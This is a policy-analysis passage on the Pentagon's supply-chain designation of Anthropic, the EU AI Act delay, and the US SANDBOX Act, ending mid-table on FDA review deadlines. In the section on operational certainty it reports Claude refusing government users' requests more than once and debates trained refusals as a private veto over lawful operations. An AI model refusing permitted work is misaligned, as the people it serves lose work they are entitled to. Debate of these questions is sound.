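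The statute in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. It required him to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record didn't show which ones he had considered.

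Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had praised Claude while the same limits were in force. Michael's memo justifying the designation said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't accept this, because nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

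Lin's third main ground was due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin concluded that giving Anthropic a chance to reply beforehand would have cleared up the mistake.

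The second designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended heavily on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its function. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority saw training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, regardless of Anthropic's motive. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) on RedState,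 a conservative site. The two judgments are therefore compatible as readings of different statutes.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that it had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Lin considered broader measures, including a ban that covered agencies with no military role, and these are harder to explain as a contract dispute. Even so, the judges interpreted Hegseth's motive very differently.

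The majority's reading of "manipulate" affects other suppliers too, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is ordinary practice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Hegseth must still show that an exclusion is necessary, so the statute doesn't automatically apply to every supplier. But a developer negotiating with the Pentagon now knows that the Secretary may be able to exclude it for a safeguard it built openly and in good faith.

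The penalty that remained after September was smaller than the one Hegseth announced in February. Lin's judgment removed the government-wide ban and the ban covering contractors' unrelated business. The appeals court kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the department, so Anthropic still lost more by refusing than just its own contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk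 Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

A day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState had reported that Anthropic did allow Claude to be used in weapons development, so the two sides may disagree about what the limits cover.

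### Operational certainty and elected control

Commanders need to know that their equipment will work. If a model refuses a task during an operation, people may die before anyone can replace it, and no inspection of a large model can rule this out. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the prospect of AI models shutting down unexpectedly "deeply sobering". He also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. One refusal was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model in 2025. Lin gave this case little weight because Anthropic had helped fix the problem and the Pentagon used a different version.

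The government also worried about Anthropic second-guessing particular missions. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic offered to make exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for authorization each time. Even if Anthropic always agreed, the military would have to reach the company whenever it needed an exception.

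The underlying argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws of war and surveillance, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may refuse military work but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This objection is strong against a company approving individual missions, but weaker against a limit that both sides know in advance, since commanders can plan to use another system. Amodei says the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. But someone must still interpret even a general limit, for example by deciding whether a particular drone is autonomous, possibly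 while it is in the air.

Anthropic's first argument on autonomous weapons is that Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It bases this belief on its training and testing of the model. The Pentagon runs its own tests and might disagree, but a supplier has good reason to warn against a use it thinks its product will fail at. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable the technology is, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They saw this as a reason to defer to the Pentagon, which distrusted the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to keep a person in charge of each strike.

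Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A government might lawfully combine scattered records into a detailed picture of millions of people, which it previously lacked the staff to do. If the contract allowed all lawful uses, the government could do this until Congress prohibited it. Anthropic's limit would rule it out unless the company agreed to a change. The principle of elected control supports leaving the choice to Congress, but it doesn't settle what should happen before Congress acts. Anthropic's limit protects civil liberties in the meantime, but it also lets a private company decide when the restriction ends.

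### What rival suppliers changed

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When a rival is willing to step in, the Pentagon loses less if talks with Anthropic fail, so it has less reason to compromise. If the rival's model is just as good and has no similar limits, Anthropic's refusal changes which company is paid and may not prevent the use Anthropic objects to.

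OpenAI, however, says it has similar limits. In July it said its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted those terms as OpenAI describes them, it can hardly object to the two limits in principle. The difference may lie in who interprets them. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's February deal was "safety theater". The July statement came more than four months later and doesn't establish what OpenAI had accepted in February.

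Anthropic kept some leverage because the Pentagon couldn't replace its models immediately. It was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove them. By April, government agencies were also seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, and Lin cited reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Those agencies evidently thought Anthropic's rivals had no ready substitute.

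Anthropic's rivals also weaken the argument for punishing it, because the Pentagon can protect itself by buying from them if they sell an equivalent model. But contractors build Claude into products that they sell to the Pentagon. Ending one contract with Anthropic would leave those copies in place, whereas an exclusion under section 4713 removes them. This justifies a ban on Claude in the department's own supply chain, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it for unrelated work.

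### What an earlier clause could have settled

In July 2025, the parties could have agreed that the limits would stay until both signed a change, that either could leave on six months' notice, and that Anthropic would keep the service running during the notice period. These terms would have been fairly easy to negotiate. Amodei later offered help with a transition, and Hegseth demanded six months of continued service when he cut Anthropic off.

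The two sides could also have listed the tasks that Claude Gov was likely to refuse and tested each new model on them before it went into use. A promise to permit all lawful uses doesn't remove refusals that come from training, so even full agreement on the disputed clause would have left part of the Pentagon's worry unresolved.

Disagreements during an operation are harder to settle. Suppose a commander believes a use is within the limits, Anthropic disagrees, and they have ten minutes to decide. If the commander may go ahead and an arbiter reviews the decision later, the military gets certainty, but the ruling may come after a strike that nobody can undo. If the limit holds until Anthropic consents, the company has the veto that Hegseth rejected. The parties could use the first rule for logistics or translation and the second for lethal force, although the Pentagon would probably have resisted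 the second even in 2025.

No contract with Anthropic would have taken away Hegseth's statutory powers. An agreed exit might have made those powers harder to use, because both statutes require him to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and a six-month departure is an obvious one. The D.C. Circuit's majority deferred to the Secretary on how to balance the risks and might have upheld the exclusion anyway. Congress could give suppliers firmer protection by limiting section 4713 to adversaries, as it did with section 3252.

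## The EU AI Act delay: negotiating against a fixed start date

Unlike Anthropic and the Pentagon, who had no agreed default, the European Union's institutions had one already written into law when they renegotiated the AI Act in 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start in stages. The most demanding apply to *high-risk* AI systems. Some of these do sensitive work in listed areas, such as employment, education, biometrics and migration. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

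Only a new regulation could move the start dates. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to propose it. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to adopt the same text. If either refused, the duties would start on time. Supporters of the original dates therefore only had to stop one of the two bodies from agreeing to a delay.

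By late 2025, however, the fixed start date had become awkward even for the Act's supporters. Companies had expected to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that explain how to meet each duty. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies. The standards were late, and governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess products. Without a delay, the duties would have started anyway, and companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

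### The trigger that the legislators dropped

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that companies had adequate support, such as standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would have begun six months after that decision for listed uses and 12 months after it for products. If the decision came late or never came, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

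The final law kept those two latest dates and removed the trigger. The table compares the fixed dates with what the trigger would have produced.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for listed uses | Start for products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| No trigger (final law) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

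The duties can't start earlier under the final law than they would have under the proposal, and they may start later. Anyone who wanted an early start lost the chance of one.

The trigger had its own problems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the availability of standards alone would not have started the countdown, because the Commission still had to issue its decision. The Commission would have controlled the start date within limits, and people could have argued about what "adequate" meant. Companies with experts on the standards committees could also have delayed the start by working slowly, but only until the latest date allowed.

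The final regulation doesn't explain why the trigger was dropped, but legal certainty is the most likely reason. A company can't easily plan months of testing and paperwork around a decision that might come at any time. Two days after the proposal appeared, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. The Council replaced the trigger with the two fixed dates in its negotiating position of 13 March 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Parliament also wanted fixed deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reported on a committee vote five days later. The change also removed the Commission's discretion, which may have appealed to both the Council and Parliament.

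### Whether the approaching date moved anyone

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, and the first *trilogue*, a negotiation between the three institutions, took place the same day, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). A second trilogue in April failed. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen was still "very confident" of a deal at the next meeting, on 6 May, and the negotiators reached one. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

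The deal took 82 days to enter into force. At that pace, negotiators had to reach it by 12 May to meet the 2 August date. They knew the timetable was tight. Before the April meeting, Ropes & Gray's *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway* (2026) had described a schedule in which formal adoption came just ahead of the August date. The parties reached agreement soon after the April failure, which is consistent with the deadline having pushed them to agree.

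The Commission published the AI omnibus and a separate omnibus on data rules on the same day. Parliament was still working on the data proposal when negotiators settled the AI text in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026). The August start date probably explains some of the difference in speed, but the data proposal covered other laws and may have been harder to agree on.

Parliament and the Council had both accepted a later start by 26 March, more than four months before the deadline, so the speed of the negotiations doesn't show that the deadline changed anyone's position on the delay. By the time the trilogues began, neither body was prepared to veto the delay to keep the August 2026 start date. The Commission had also effectively lost its trigger, since neither of the bodies that would vote on the law wanted it. The approaching date could therefore influence only the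 rest of the package.

The start date may have mattered more before March, when each body was deciding whether to accept a delay at all. Supporters of the AI Act may have been in the same position as the safety body that accepted extra autonomy to avoid a total stop. If the duties had started without standards or inspectors, companies might have ignored them, and that failure could have discredited the Act. A legislator who feared this had reason to accept a delay, even though the stricter rules would have taken effect by default.

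### What changed between the proposal and the law

The Commission conceded several points besides the trigger, and on most of them the final law requires more of companies than the proposal did.

| Matter | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Registering systems in listed areas that providers judge not to be high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with less to report |
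| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage companies to ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's duties apply directly | Machinery law takes over, with AI requirements to be added |

The largest addition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is a ban on selling AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Businesses and other users break the rule only if they use a system to make such material.

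The evidence that the bans were traded for the delay is weak, even though they gave something to people who care about protection. The regulation's stated reason for the bans is the spread of "nudification" apps since the AI Act's adoption, which would have been a reason to ban them even without a delay. The bans were also only a concession if somebody on the other side opposed them, and few politicians would want to defend these apps.

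The shorter period for marking content and the surviving registration duty look more like concessions, because in each case legislators rejected part of what the Commission had asked for. They also wrote into the law the inspection and fining powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of leaving the Commission to define them later. None of these changes restored the original date, and the staff-knowledge duty is still weaker than in the 2024 Act, which required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI.

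Companies also won concessions. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. The change for machinery is more consequential because the high-risk duties will no longer apply automatically to AI in machinery, as they would have under the 2024 Act. Instead, the Commission must first add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and they take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects. The regulation requires the Commission to have them in force by 2 August 2028, but if it is late, machinery will have no equivalent AI requirements in the meantime.

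### Changing the high-risk list unless someone objects

The AI Act can also be loosened without a new regulation. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, and remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The Commission makes these changes by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators have lent it.

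The 2026 regulation did not change Article 7, but it extended the procedure in Article 97 to new kinds of delegated act. Once the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of a change, each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't. The Act also uses this kind of deemed approval for some real-world tests of AI systems.

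Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act, just as they could veto the Omnibus. But the Omnibus needed both of them to vote for it, while a delegated act takes effect unless one of them objects. Objecting is also difficult, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires a majority of all Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council, which means a large majority of governments representing most of the EU's population. Parliament has 720 seats, so an objection needs 361 votes. If the Commission removed a hiring tool from the list, and 350 members voted to object, 200 voted against objecting and 170 stayed away, the objection would fail and the tool would come off the list, even though most of those who voted wanted to keep it on.

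People who want to keep a use on the list therefore have to act, and every absent member helps the Commission. The Commission has the same advantage when it adds a use, because opponents need the same 361 votes. It also chooses what to propose and when the time limit starts.

The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can revoke the power at any time, but changes already in force would stand.

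The Omnibus added another use for this procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's duties for products because other EU product laws protect people at least as well. The limits must not reduce the Act's overall protection. If the Commission notified its decision on the last permitted day, objections would close in November 2027, or in February 2028 with an extension. Both dates fall before the product duties begin, so some of those duties may never apply to certain products.

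### Arguments over the delay

The Commission justified the delay by arguing that starting without standards, guidance and national authorities would significantly raise the cost of compliance. For example, a company might build its records around its own reading of the Act and have to redo them when a standard was published. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, but that estimate covers the whole proposal, not just the delay.

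The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This argument is hard to accept for the start date, because Parliament and the Council adopted an obvious alternative to the trigger.

The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the duties would stay the same. But a duty that starts in December 2027 does not protect a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in spring 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, noted concerns about fundamental rights and a risk of upsetting the fragile balance legislators had reached in the original negotiations.

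Some effects of the delay will outlast it. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling it, unchanged, in 2030. AI developers update their products often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

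Delay also rewards those who prepared late. National governments were behind in setting up their authorities, and this became one of the reasons for a postponement that the same governments approved in the Council. Companies that were ready for August 2026 had already spent money that slower rivals could put off spending.

The greater danger is that companies will expect another delay. Suppose preparing costs a company 10, while being unprepared when the duties start costs it 25. It should prepare only if it thinks the chance of the duties starting on schedule is above 40 percent. If one postponement lowers its estimate from 80 percent to 35, it stops preparing. When many companies reason this way, fewer are ready as the date approaches, which strengthens the argument for a second delay.

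A fixed date doesn't remove this danger, and the trigger wouldn't have either, since its latest dates were the same. Having the standards ready would help most. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but sets no date for the standards. It does set dates for some guidance. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how the AI Act fits with product laws, and must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

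## Waivers by silence: the SANDBOX Act and the record of review deadlines

A change to the EU's high-risk list takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill in the US Senate, would apply a similar rule to requests from individual companies. If a federal agency failed to answer a request to waive one of its regulations for an AI product, the White House could treat the silence as consent. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill as S. 2750 on 10 September 2025.

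A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies test products under relaxed rules for a limited time. The SANDBOX Act would create one run by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A company could ask for a waiver of almost any federal regulation or guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write. The law firm Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* describes the result as a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion, in which agencies refrain from enforcing rules that have not been repealed.

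Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that a waiver could not suspend a federal statute or a state law, or take away a consumer's right to sue. He also lists rules that business groups want relaxed, including a lender's duty to explain why it refused someone credit, 2011 guidance on how banks manage their quantitative models, and transport rules that assume a human driver. Waiving the credit rule might achieve little, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons.

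### One application, by date

Suppose a company that builds driverless delivery vans wants a waiver from a safety regulation written for human drivers. On 1 March it files a complete application, which names the regulation, describes the benefits and foreseeable risks of waiving it, and explains how the company would reduce those risks. The following dates are based on the full text of the bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. They apply if everyone takes as long as the bill allows, OSTP grants an unanswered application the next day, and the company appeals on the day of a refusal.

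| Step | Time allowed | If the agency is silent | If the agency refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP sends the application to the agency | 14 days | 15 March | 15 March |
| Agency decides and files its reasons | 90 days | 13 June passes | 13 June |
| OSTP decides the company's appeal | 60 days | – | 12 August |
| OSTP gives the company a written agreement | 45 days after the grant | 29 July | 26 September |

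The agency may ask for one 30-day extension, which would move its deadline to 13 July. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, notes that the director doesn't have to grant it. The group also considers three months a daunting limit for agencies with broad duties, even in good times.

If the agency files nothing by the deadline, the director "shall presume" that its head does not object and "may proceed with the application". Silence therefore removes the agency from the decision and leaves the director free to grant the waiver, but it doesn't grant the waiver automatically. The bill gives the director no deadline for granting it, and a director who disliked the application could apparently leave it unanswered.

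An agency's silence would also weaken later safeguards. Before a waiver takes effect, the company must sign an agreement with terms for reducing any risk described in the agency's record of its decision. If the agency never answered, there would be no record and so no listed risks for those terms to address. The notice that warns consumers about a product's risks relies on the same record. The bill's list of decisions that courts can review includes the agency's record but not a waiver granted after silence. A court might still hear a challenge to such a waiver under general administrative law, but the challenger would first have to argue that the court has the power to review it.

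An agency that expects the director to overrule it therefore does better to file a detailed refusal than to stay silent, because the agreement must still deal with the risks the agency described. However, refusing takes far more work. The agency must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it can't approve part of the request or ask for changes. It must also identify the information it relied on.

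The harm must also fit one of three categories: health and safety, economic damage, or unfair and deceptive trade practices. Economic damage covers only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A regulator worried that a hiring system invades applicants' privacy would have to present the harm as an unfair practice or fit it into another category.

The agency's one way to gain time is to refuse unless the company makes specified changes. The company then has 60 days to revise the application, and the agency has up to 60 days to review it again. The presumption of consent refers only to the original 90-day deadline, so silence in this second review may not count as approval. A reluctant agency could use this route to stall, although it would have to propose real changes and the company could try to appeal.

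The 90-day deadline mostly favours the applicant. It doesn't pause while the agency waits for missing data, so a company gains nothing by answering questions quickly. It also stays the same however many applications arrive. If an agency has staff to review ten requests properly in 90 days and receives 40, it must skim most of them, refuse them on thin evidence or let them through. The bill provides no money for extra reviewers. An administration that wanted more waivers could get them by cutting the agency's staff, without changing the regulations.

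### The director as applicant and judge

The OSTP director can also submit an application whenever the director thinks a waiver would advance the development or use of AI in the United States. If the application succeeds, OSTP publishes the waiver, and any company may apply to use it. This lets the director start loosening a rule for a whole industry without waiting for a company to ask.

If an agency refuses the director's application, the director prepares a statement answering its objections and then decides whether the statement is good enough, so OSTP could, as Kraus puts it, decide whether to approve its own appeal. The director must explain in writing how the agency's concerns have been met, and a court could examine that explanation if it agrees to hear a challenge. But nobody outside OSTP has to agree with the explanation. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large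 technology companies, objected that OSTP could overrule independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to operate with some independence from the White House.

Unlike an Oregon school superintendent, the director could both make the offer and choose the fall-back. This also weakens the agency in negotiations over other people's applications, where its bargaining power comes almost entirely from doubt about how the director will rule. Suppose a full waiver is worth 100 to the van company and each day of waiting costs it 0.2, as in the earlier stalling example, so a 60-day appeal costs it 12. If the company is certain to win the appeal, it will reject any compromise worth less than 88. If it sees only a 60 percent chance of winning and expects nothing if it loses, it will accept a compromise worth 48 or more.

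### Renewals and the second signature

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can request up to four two-year renewals, for a maximum of ten years. The agency whose rule is on hold has no vote. The director must grant a renewal unless a material change in circumstances or relevant information requires a new application, or the company has broken its agreement and can't remedy the breach.

In practice, a company that follows its agreement and requests renewal can expect to keep its waiver past the two-year limit. Anyone who wants the regulation restored has to persuade the director that something material has changed.

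New evidence of harm might meet that test at renewal, but it may not end a waiver sooner. The bill lets the director revoke a waiver if the company breaks its agreement and fails to correct the problem within 30 days, a period the director can extend. It lists no other ground for revocation. If the vans braked badly in snow while the company complied with every term, the revocation clause would not clearly apply. The company would have to report an injury within 72 hours, and victims could sue, but the agency could not penalise the company for breaking the waived rule. An agency could close this gap by insisting on a term that suspends the waiver after a serious accident, provided it had answered in time to list that risk.

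The programme ends 12 years after OSTP sets it up, and the bill has no rule for waivers still running on that date. Some may be unnecessary by then because Congress has already amended or repealed the regulations they waive. Each year, the director would send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal, and Congress could adopt the changes by simple majorities in both chambers, without a filibuster in the Senate. A regulation on the list would stay as it is unless Congress voted to change it.

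The agency may have one strong power left, which is to refuse to sign. The waiver "shall not be effective" until the company enters into a written agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The bill requires the director to supply the agreement within 45 days of the grant, and lets a company challenge the director's failure to do so in court. The bill sets no deadline for the agency head to sign and no consequence for refusing.

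Read literally, this lets an agency head who has lost the appeal block the waiver anyway by refusing to sign. The regulation would stay in force during the deadlock, the reverse of the default at the review stage. OSTP could reply that signing is a formality and that an appeal would be pointless if the loser could undo the result this way. The agency could answer that Congress deliberately named its head as a party. The company would have to wait for the courts to decide, though the president might settle the matter sooner by dismissing the agency head, if the law allowed it. It is also unclear whether the signature requirement covers waivers granted after silence, since the clause mentions only those granted by an agency head or by the director on appeal.

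### The case for a deadline, and the bill's fate

Supporters argue that outdated rules delay useful products and that nobody measures the harm this causes. Cruz's examples include AI tools that help stroke patients recover, and he warns that China will lead in AI if American companies can't move quickly. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, presents the bill as simplifying regulation "while preserving accountability". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed it for encouraging regulatory flexibility, according to *WTAS*, the committee's collection of endorsements. The think tank R Street notes in *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* that OSTP would have to report to Congress on how well the waivers worked. A successful trial could then show which rules are unnecessary.

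These are arguments for allowing waivers, and most of them would hold if silence counted as refusal. The narrower case for treating silence as consent is that an agency that ignores an application can block a product without giving a reason anyone can test, and a small company may run out of money while it waits. Presumed consent gives the agency an incentive to answer. A court order or an automatic referral to a higher official could do the same without assuming the product is safe.

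Critics object to who would hold the power as well as to the deadline. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, an alliance of more than 220 groups, wrote to congressional leaders on 9 December 2025 with "significant concerns" about the bill. Goodwin argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that exemptions for individual businesses are a way to hand out political favours with little transparency or oversight. The risk of favouritism is real, since the director would decide appeals and renewals for named companies. The charge about transparency is too strong, because OSTP would have to publish its criteria for assessing risk after public comment and report every successful applicant to Congress each year. But the public would have no right to comment on a particular application, and the agency would have to consult only the private sector and technical experts.

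The practical effect may be smaller than either side expects. Kraus notes that the Trump administration had already begun removing some of the rules and guidance that companies might otherwise ask to have waived. He also argues that some rules need to be replaced rather than removed, because driverless cars still need safety standards, but different ones.

The bill has not advanced since its introduction. As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), listed no cosponsors and no further action. Cruz's own committee, Senate Commerce, left the bill off the agenda for its 16 September voting session (*Executive Session 25*, 2026). Six days later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still attacking it as an "unprecedented mechanism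 for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cruz will therefore lose control of the committee. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, could take over. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her plan calls for federal safety standards and independent audits before companies release advanced models. S. 2750 will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

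The idea of an AI sandbox has more support than this bill does. The White House asked Congress for sandboxes in March 2026, according to *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws* (Reyner, 2026). *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* (Americans for Financial Reform, 2026) describes a separate bill for financial companies, which passed a House committee on 24 June, and a companion measure that senators put into their cryptocurrency bill in July. *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 78 organizations asked the Senate to remove the measure. They want financial companies to keep developing AI under the existing consumer and civil rights rules. Some conservatives also doubt the design of S. 2750. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which favours lower taxes and lighter regulation, called for a better one in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025).

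### Tacit approval in the EU AI Act

The EU has already enacted a shorter deadline. Article 60 of the AI Act covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real conditions, outside a regulatory sandbox and before the systems go on sale. The provider sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, both the plan and the test count as approved.

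Tacit approval applies only where national law provides for it. Elsewhere the provider must wait for explicit authorisation, however long it takes. A company planning the same test in two member states could therefore start on day 31 in one and still be waiting in the other. Explicit authorisation is required by default, even in a country that has never considered the question.

Thirty days is a third of the time an American agency would get, but much less is at stake. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, while a SANDBOX waiver could last ten years. In most cases participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. Authorities can inspect without warning and stop a test that goes wrong.

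These conditions limit the damage from approving a plan that nobody examined. If a hiring system ranks an applicant badly during a test, the employer can discard the ranking. If a driverless van hits someone, the harm can't be undone, so approval by timeout would be reckless for the van even though it is tolerable for the hiring system. The conditions work only if someone enforces them, and an authority that is too busy to read the plan may also lack the time to inspect the test.

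### What deadlines did to drug approvals

No agency has yet handled an application under the SANDBOX Act, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs under deadlines for decades. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to deciding most applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for standard applications.

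If the FDA misses a review deadline, the company still can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. The pressure on the agency to meet its deadlines is political and financial, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years and watches how often the FDA meets its targets.

Even this weaker kind of deadline changed the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals began to cluster in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

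| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

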